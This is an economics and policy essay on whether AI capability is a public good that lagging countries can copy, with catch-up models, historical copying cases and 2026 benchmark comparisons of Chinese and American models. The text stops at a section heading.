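# Is AI capability a public good that lagging countries can copy, and what does the answer mean for the US-China AI race?

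## What would make AI capability a public good?

In economics, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Street lighting and national defence are common examples. The word "public" refers to these two properties, not to who pays. Private firms produce some public goods, and many government services do not qualify.

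Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a public good matters because the United States and China are competing to build it. If AI capability were a public good between countries, China would soon have whatever American companies developed first, and the United States would gain very little by racing. If the leader can keep others from using what it develops, its lead could last. "AI capability" is a loose term that covers ideas, computer files, chips, paid services and the working habits of the people who use them, and some of these are easier for a latecomer to copy than others.

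### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A grain of rice is rival, while a symphony is not, since any number of people can enjoy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson made this property central to the modern theory of public goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. Land is excludable because its owner can fence it, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Together the two properties give four kinds of good.

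| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Whether a good is public or private can change with technology and law enforcement. Radio used to be a public good because broadcasters had no easy way to stop anyone with a receiver from listening, but digital technology gave them one. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police go after thieves. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* adds a middle category for goods that become rival only when crowded, such as roads and swimming pools.

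*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the definitions to countries: a good is non-rival if one country's having it takes nothing from another's, and non-excludable if no country can keep another from having it. Excluding a country is much harder than turning away a customer who does not pay, especially when the country is a great power with its own engineers, budget and intelligence service. Governments still try, and the paper observes that American limits on technology transfer in January 2025 had already begun to exclude countries.

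### Romer on ideas

The economist Paul Romer, who shared the Nobel prize in 2018, supplied the piece of theory that matters most here. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) he asks the reader to imagine a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. It then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. It does not pay for the design again. If A stands for the designs and X for the factories and workers, then

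F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X).

Suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Two factories would then produce three times the original storage, so doubling everything more than doubles the output:

F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X).

If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue covers the factory and the wages but not the design. Firms will therefore invest in designs only if they can keep others from using them, at least for a while. For this reason, Romer describes technology as a "partially excludable" non-rival good, which puts it somewhere between a club good and a public good.

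He also says that rivalry depends only on the technology, while excludability depends on the law as well. His example of excludability is the code of a computer program, which an owner can protect by copyright or encryption. No government can make an idea rival, but governments and firms can make it harder to obtain. Much of the argument about AI concerns how much harder they can make it, and for how long.

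Romer contrasts a design with a skill such as the ability to add, which exists only in a particular person who cannot be in two places at once. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. An AI company's knowledge includes both designs and skills of this kind.

### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In pre-training, the model, a network of simple calculating units, works through billions or trillions of examples. As it does, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units, to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training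 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

Building a leading system from scratch this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Each answer then takes more computing. Developers usually build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to models such as GPT-5. Developers sell the answers by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and get answers back. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights and provides only answers, and open-weight if anyone may download the weights.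 People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of them come without their training data or training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

The main American developers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), keep their strongest models closed. But American companies also publish weights. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are available worldwide, and the United States does not restrict their export, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM), which grew out of Tsinghua University. They have published the weights of many of their leading models, so each country can copy from the other.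 Publishing weights fits China's 2025 action plan on AI governance, which calls for open-source communities across borders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as industrial examples of that policy.

### Five parts of AI capability

Different parts of AI capability belong in different boxes of the table. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), by Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, treats AI as excludable but non-rival, which fits only some of those parts. A provisional sorting follows.

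| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Provisional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Know-how**: the ideas, methods and experience needed to build and train a model | Written methods no, personal experience yes | Until someone publishes it or takes it to a new employer | Public good once published, club good while secret |
| **Weights** | No | While the model is closed | Club good if closed, public good if open |
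| **Answers** | Only when the servers are busy | Mostly | Club good |
| **Compute**: chips, and the calculations done on them | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| **Adoption**: the use of AI across a country's firms, government and armed forces | Mostly | Mostly | Closest to a private good |

Compute is clearly not a public good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a chip running one laboratory's calculations cannot run another's at the same time, and that whoever has the chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it. A spy could photograph a chip's design, but somebody would still have to manufacture the chip.

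Algorithms are at the other end, because their inventors can keep them private before publication but have little control over who uses them afterwards. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A researcher's experience of what goes wrong in a large training run is harder to pass on. It spreads when the researcher changes jobs or, slowly, through teaching.

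A developer in either the United States or China can make its model weights a public good by publishing them. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Developers can only partly exclude others from using their models' answers. A developer can refuse an account to a customer or to a whole country, but a customer who receives an answer can copy it as easily as any other text. The customer can also use it to train another model, which is called distillation.

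Adoption fits the table worst because each country has to do most of the work itself: training staff, rewriting software and changing how offices run. Access to a model does not guarantee any of this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that developers in the US and China took up Chinese open models, as did scientists, with little difference between American-dominated and Chinese-dominated institutions. But Chinese models were selectively absent from patent documents, where inventions move towards commercial use. This is only indirect evidence about commercial adoption, since a firm may use a model and choose not to mention it in a patent.

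### Quasi-public and impure public goods

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies language models (AI models that work with text) as a whole as "quasi-public goods". They are non-rival until congestion sets in, and developers choose how excludable to make them. The paper rates models' publicness from 0 to 1 by averaging scores for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to outsiders. Llama ranks first with 0.77, followed by Qwen (0.63), Claude (0.54), Gemini (0.52) and ChatGPT (0.38).

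Open models score higher than closed ones, as expected, but the order at the top is shaky. Zhang and Zhang credit Llama's first place mainly to its benefits to outsiders, yet they score Qwen slightly higher there, 0.60 against 0.55. Qwen also scores higher on non-excludability, 1.00 against 0.75. It scores lower on non-rivalry, 0.30 against 1.00, which the index measures by limits on API use and by the number of users or downloads. Those measures may be relevant to a hosted service, but they don't apply to a file of weights, which is equally non-rival for both models. If both got full marks for non-rivalry, Qwen would lead, 0.87 to 0.77.

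Their history of OpenAI is more useful. On the same kind of index, the company's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. Weights were no harder to copy in 2023 than in 2019, but OpenAI had stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that weights alone are "inert", because a frontier model requires private complements such as compute and energy to do anything. They class frontier models as "impure public goods" or club goods, and compare them to a library with free books and a catalogue so vast that readers must hire a guide. Access to what is in the books is therefore not a public good, even though the books themselves are.

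This is a fair description of the bundle, but how much it matters depends on who lacks the complements. Oral rehydration therapy, a favourite example of Romer's retold in *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), is a mixture of salts, sugar and water that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The ingredients cost almost nothing, so the recipe is nearly all that anyone needs. A frontier model requires much more than a recipe. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, finds that stakeholders in countries less prepared for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. It also warns that openness without shared computing can leave countries dependent. China already has data centres and experienced laboratories, so the objection has less force there than in a poor country.

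### Copying, catching up and power

People discussing AI as a public good often conflate three claims: that others can copy AI, that others are copying it, and that a copy gives them equal power.

A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Claude's weights are as easy to copy as Llama's, which Meta has released, but a competitor who has never got into Anthropic's computers has no file to copy.

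Test scores alone cannot show whether Chinese developers are copying American ones. When a Chinese model matches an American one some months later, its makers may have read published research, trained on the American model's answers, stolen something, or had the same idea themselves. A government that wants to slow them down needs a different tool for each of these, and the only one for independent invention is to restrict the resources developers need, such as chips.

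Countries need more than the same model to have equal power. Developers sell a service, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and publishing the weights does not provide the tools, serving capacity or contractual guarantees that go with it. Two countries with the same weights may also have very different numbers of chips to run them on, and so get very different numbers of answers a day. Newer "reasoning" models solve harder problems by using more computing power on each one, so a country short of chips may also get worse answers from the same weights.

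## Could latecomers freely copy earlier technologies?

Economists used to assume that latecomers could freely copy earlier technologies. The standard model of growth, which Robert Solow published in 1956, treats technology as a public good between countries, with every country drawing on the same pool of knowledge (Ertur and Koch 2009). In the model, countries end up rich or poor mainly because they save and invest at different rates, and no country is poor because it lacks access to technology.

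The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a backward country could industrialise faster than the pioneers had, because it could borrow machines and methods that others had spent decades developing and skip the ones that had failed. In his account, though, this required German banks and the Russian state to supply capital and direction that Britain, which industrialised first and more slowly, had needed less.

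If Gerschenkron was right, some of the leader's work in a technology race also benefits its rivals. How much they gain depends on how fast they can absorb what the leader already knows.

### The Nelson-Phelps model

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) set out a model of this process that economists still use. It started from the example of American farmers. Those with more education adopted new techniques sooner because they could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones, while the others sensibly waited until a neighbour had profited from them. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) later applied the model to countries and described it as a formal version of Gerschenkron's hypothesis.

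Let T be the level of technology at the frontier, which grows at a constant rate g, and let A be the level that the follower actually uses. The follower improves in proportion to the gap:

dA/dt = Φ(T − A).

Φ (phi) is the speed of absorption. If Φ were 1 per year and the frontier did not advance, a follower would close 63% of the gap in a year.

Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate, Φ(T/A − 1). It is high when the follower is far behind, since there is a lot to copy, and it falls as A approaches T. Once it has fallen to g, leader and follower grow at the same pace and the ratio between them stops changing. Setting Φ(T/A − 1) = g gives

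A/T = Φ/(Φ + g).

So the follower never draws level while the frontier keeps moving. The lag, w, is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The frontier's level w years ago was T × e^(−gw), and setting that equal to A gives

w = ln(1 + g/Φ)/g.

If the follower's absorption rate Φ and the frontier's growth rate g are both 1 a year, the frontier multiplies by about 2.7 every year. The follower settles at half the leader's level, with a lag of 8.3 months. If the frontier speeds up to g = 2 and the follower absorbs no faster, the follower drops to a third of the leader's level, but its lag shrinks to 6.6 months.

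| Φ (a year) | g (a year) | Follower's level, A/T | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 8.3 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 4.2 months |

The follower in the second row appears to be catching up if the gap is measured in months, but falling behind if it is measured in levels. The lag in months shrinks because the leader advances further each month. A shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that copying has become easier, unless we also know how fast the frontier has been moving. This matters for AI because people usually state the gap between American and Chinese models in months.

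One advantage of measuring the gap in months is that it doesn't require a unit of capability. Calling one model "half as capable" as another requires a scale, and there is no agreed scale for AI.

### What copying costs

The equation does not explain why any country would lead. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why a country that has to pay for innovation would not just wait for the technology to arrive. The usual answer is that copying costs money too. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995), followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing, but only over some range. Copying gets more expensive as fewer uncopied ideas remain, so followers slow down as they approach the leader.

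Copying a technology can be only modestly cheaper than inventing it. A 1981 survey by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner covered 48 new products in the American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. The imitators were companies in the same country as the inventor, with similar engineers and suppliers.

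A follower may also be too far behind to copy at all. In the Nelson-Phelps equation, a larger gap always means faster growth, without limit, which is implausible for a country with no engineers. Benhabib and Spiegel test a variant in which copying adds Φ(1 − A/T) to the follower's growth rate, which can never exceed Φ however large the gap. If the frontier grows faster than Φ and the follower invents little of its own, the follower keeps falling further behind. In the example with Φ = 1 and g = 2, the level of a country that only copied would fall towards zero relative to the leader's, instead of settling at a third of it.

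Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 support this variant. They estimate that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. China is far above it, at least for ordinary technologies. But schooling is a crude measure of the ability to absorb a frontier technology, and a country needs far more of that ability to keep up with a technology that improves several-fold a year than it needed to keep up with the American economy of the 1960s.

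### Two centuries of adoption

The broadest evidence on how technologies spread comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which follows 25 technologies, invented between 1779 and 1983, across 139 countries. For each technology and country, the paper fits a curve of use over time. A longer adoption lag (the technology arrived later) moves the curve to the right, while a lower intensity of use (people used it less after it arrived) moves the curve down, so the method can separate the two.

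The average lag is 42 years, but it has shrunk enormously.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Adoption lags fell faster outside the West than within it, so the two groups converged in how soon they adopted technologies, but they diverged in how intensively they used them. The average country uses a technology at 47% of the Western level, and the gap is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for about three quarters of the widening of the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. In the twentieth century, differences in intensity of use accounted for most of the widening.

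The 42-year lag can't be used to predict the gap between the United States and China. Two thirds of the cases come from countries in the poorest third of the world, and the lags are estimated from the shape of the adoption curves rather than taken from historical records. The pattern is still useful, because a technology can reach every country within a few years and leave them further apart than before.

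A country can also use a telephone without knowing how to make one, and the knowledge behind a product may spread less easily than the product itself. Keller (2002), in *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, estimated how much one country's research spending benefited others between 1970 and 1995. The benefit halved with every 1,200 kilometres of distance. Taken literally, this would mean that Beijing, more than 9,000 kilometres from San Francisco, gets almost no benefit from US research there.

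Distance, however, seems to be a proxy for trade, foreign investment and language skills. In an earlier paper, *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier* (2001), Keller found that trade explained most of the differences in how much technology passed between pairs of countries. Foreign investment and language skills explained about 15% each, and the three together accounted for nearly all of the effect of distance. This suggests that decades of trade and investment gave China much more access to American technology than distance alone would predict, and that governments can reduce that access by restricting trade or investment.

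The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge has become more global over time. Keller, using productivity data, found that it had become much more global by the 1990s. In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2017) looked at which earlier patents American patents cited from 1976 to 2015 and found that citations had become more local, both within and between countries. The two measures are different, and neither is much use for studying AI, where researchers post their papers and code online.

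### The Soviet atomic bomb

Averages over many countries are weak evidence about a great power that puts its best scientists and its spies to work on a single technology. The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous example. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, when the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

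The first Soviet atomic bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of its design. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but their government wanted the one it knew would work, and they did not test theirs until 1951.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. That is a lot in an arms race, but less than such a complete theft might suggest, because the design was a small part of the job. Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of American spending on the bomb, and more than four fifths went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find its own uranium and build its own reactors. Its crash programme took four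 years, a year longer than the original American one.

### Stolen plans for a stealth fighter

China had, if anything, more help when it set out to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) lists the sources of that help. Hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. China got hold of an older stealth plane that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western firms, and bought engines and radars to take apart.

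The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work on it began. Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22. Its small forward wings make it easier to see on radar, and its early engines were underpowered Russian ones. China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

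They contrast this with the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany had little experience of building modern warships, and its navy ignored much of what it learned about the British design, but Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

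Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. When weapons were simpler, a country with good general industry could use it to make them. Krupp applied its steelmaking directly to German armour plate, and car makers could produce tanks. A stealth fighter requires skills that no car maker has. If three screws protrude from its skin by less than an eighth of an inch, it loses much of its protection from radar.

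Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States could no longer make a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Gilli and Gilli conclude that knowledge and experience are "not public goods that can be easily and cheaply appropriated".

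Even exact instructions may be useless without the right machine. A spy ring gave the Soviet navy information on how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut such propellers.

Some of Gilli and Gilli's evidence is weaker than their argument. They say that China saved only 14 to 20% on the cost of each aircraft, but their own figures ($100–120 million against $143 million) imply 16 to 30%. The cost of one more aircraft is also a poor measure of what copying saves, because copying reduces the cost of design, not materials. They note that the F-22 took about twenty years to develop, as China's aircraft did, so theft seems to have saved no time. But China started from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, so developing a rough equivalent of the F-22 in the time it took Lockheed looks more like a success for copying than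 a failure.

Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that Gilli and Gilli had neglected law and trade. He argued that governments impose export controls because technical difficulty is not enough of a barrier, and that great powers also buy and sell advanced weapons. If he is right, part of China's trouble came from American policy and not from the aircraft themselves. Gilli and Gilli responded in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also in The Diplomat, that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in engines and software as well as in stealth.

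Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars they had criticised, had warned that weapons would become more "lootable" as they shared more technology with commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in a *Correspondence* (2019) in the same journal. The think tank CNAS (2019) was more pessimistic about America's position, arguing that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

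China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and put Chinese engines in the later ones, so its engine trouble delayed the program but did not stop it. American officers still see a gap in China's understanding of how to use stealth. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), an Air Force analysis found that China attributes the success of American stealth to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a larger way of fighting. The US Air Force is not a neutral judge of its main rival, but the claim fits Gilli and Gilli's point that some knowledge can't be learned from a blueprint.

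### Is AI more like the bomb or the fighter?

Training a frontier model from scratch resembles building a fighter jet in that much of what researchers learn from failed runs is tacit. But AI is a commercial technology, and Chinese internet companies employ many people who do much the same work as their American counterparts. In this respect, China's AI industry is closer to Germany in 1906, which already had Krupp's foundries, than to China's aircraft industry in the 1990s.

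Like an atomic bomb, a frontier model needs a scarce physical input. A Chinese laboratory that knew every detail of an American training run would still need the chips to repeat it, much as Soviet physicists who had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb still needed plutonium.

Stolen weights have no real parallel in either case. A file of weights is the product itself, while someone who steals the plans of an F-22 still has to build the plane. The kind of tacit knowledge that protected the F-22 therefore matters mainly for building the next model.

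How long such a theft would help depends on what the thief wants. Suppose a follower steals everything the leader has and starts level with it. In the Nelson-Phelps model, its position t years later is

A/T = r + (1 − r) × e^(−(Φ + g)t),

where r is the ratio Φ/(Φ + g) at which it would have settled anyway. With Φ = g = 1, the follower is back to 68% of the frontier after six months and 57% after a year, against the 50% it would have had without stealing anything. The decline would be slower if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research, since Φ would then rise.

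A stolen fighter design soon loses most of its value, because a fighter has to beat the other side's current fighter. A bomb only has to work, so the Soviet Union could end the American monopoly with its first test in 1949 without matching the American arsenal. If competition in AI depends on having the best model, a latecomer must keep copying or learn to invent. But one good copy may be enough to provide a particular ability, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid, for as long as those flaws remain.

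## How far behind are Chinese models, and is the gap closing?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have usually been four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap narrowed so much in the first half of 2026 that some American commentators declared it closed in July. It widened again in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. The size of the gap depends on which tests are counted and on whether it is measured in months or in points on a scale.

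### Putting models on one scale

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. No single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the old model fails nearly everything on a hard test and the new one gets nearly everything right on an easy test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets around this problem. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

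p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. A computer looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests to be compared, as long as results from enough other models link those tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a version of this method that also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

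With such a scale, one can read off the lag, which is what people usually mean when they say that China is "six months behind". The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that it is a forecast and therefore much less certain. If the leader is G points ahead, then

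lag = G / (leader's past speed)

forward-looking gap = G / (follower's future speed).

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year. The follower is about seven months behind. If it gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to reach the leader's current score.

### Lags of four to eight months

Epoch measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones on each day since 2023. It defined the lag as the time since the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting a difference of up to one point as a tie. In data up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. An American model held the top score throughout.

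In a second study, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were four months behind on average and scored 8 points lower.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields, weighted the fields equally and estimated ability by item response theory. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

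Most of the disagreement comes from three benchmarks. On the other six, V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. These are the three on which it was far behind:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

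CAISI does not publish PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to its puzzles. Critics have objected that outsiders can't check such tests. The complaint is fair, because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks. But secret tests have an advantage, because developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by training the model on it. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

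Epoch's independent index gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150, so CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag looks about right for this model. The estimate is less reliable for China as a whole, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scores 151.0 on the same index, which puts it five to six and a half months behind.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag for a newer model. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) was about level overall with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Like DeepSeek, Z.ai reported a much smaller gap than CAISI found. It placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old.

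Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated company networks. Taking over the main network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks, and it matched one nearly seven months older on the network. The institute had found that open models from most of 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

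UK AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. It also warned against assuming the trend would continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing, and no open model had yet matched them.

### Why 8 points can mean four months

At 14 points a year, a leader gains 8 points in about seven months. But Epoch found a lag of only four months for open models, mainly because of how it handles uncertainty.

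Every ECI score is an estimate. Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points in the data for this study, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can therefore count as equal, which shortens the measured lag. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

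The frontier was moving faster than its long-run trend, which can explain the remaining month or so. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by 11.7 points, or about 16.5 a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes just under six months.

So the four-month figure means that open models were not statistically distinguishable from closed models from four months earlier. Six months is the better estimate for most purposes.

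The same data show that the lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. American models had hardly improved in that time, and the new GPT-4o was less than 3 points ahead of GPT-4. By early 2026, the lag had fallen to between four and six months, but the gap had grown to 8 points. The Nelson-Phelps model predicts this pattern when the frontier speeds up and the follower doesn't absorb new technology any faster.

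### Gaps of a few per cent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% on a leaderboard of users' preferences. On such leaderboards, people pick the better of two anonymous answers, and the models get chess-style ratings. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, so a percentage of a rating means little. With ratings around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is still a small lead, but it reflects preferences between answers to users' questions, not how the models do on the hardest problems.

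Gaps measured in test scores can also mislead, because on any test with a maximum score, the gap shrinks as both sides approach full marks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a test of graduate-level science and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so DeepSeek's model got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

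### Kimi K3

The strongest evidence that China had caught up was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 and soon released with open weights. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time.

Kimi K3 entered a ranking of front-end coding, which means writing the part of a website that users see, in first place. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* notes that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. Kimi K3 also came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

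Kimi K3 did much worse in advanced mathematics and hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks that let an intruder run any code. The best American models succeeded with 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 succeeded with none.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
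|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, preference rating | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert-level mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Full exploits of browser flaws, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.3 | 162.5 |

The hacking results were preliminary, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see everything the models could do. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the best American models.

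#### The case that China had caught up

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead "gone" because the much cheaper Kimi K3 had caught up with models that were at the frontier only weeks before. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the front-end ranking, told Fortune (2026) that open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

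Coding is one of the main things companies pay for, and Kimi K3 was near the top of both a broad index and one ranking. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 estimates Kimi K3's lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

#### The case that it had not

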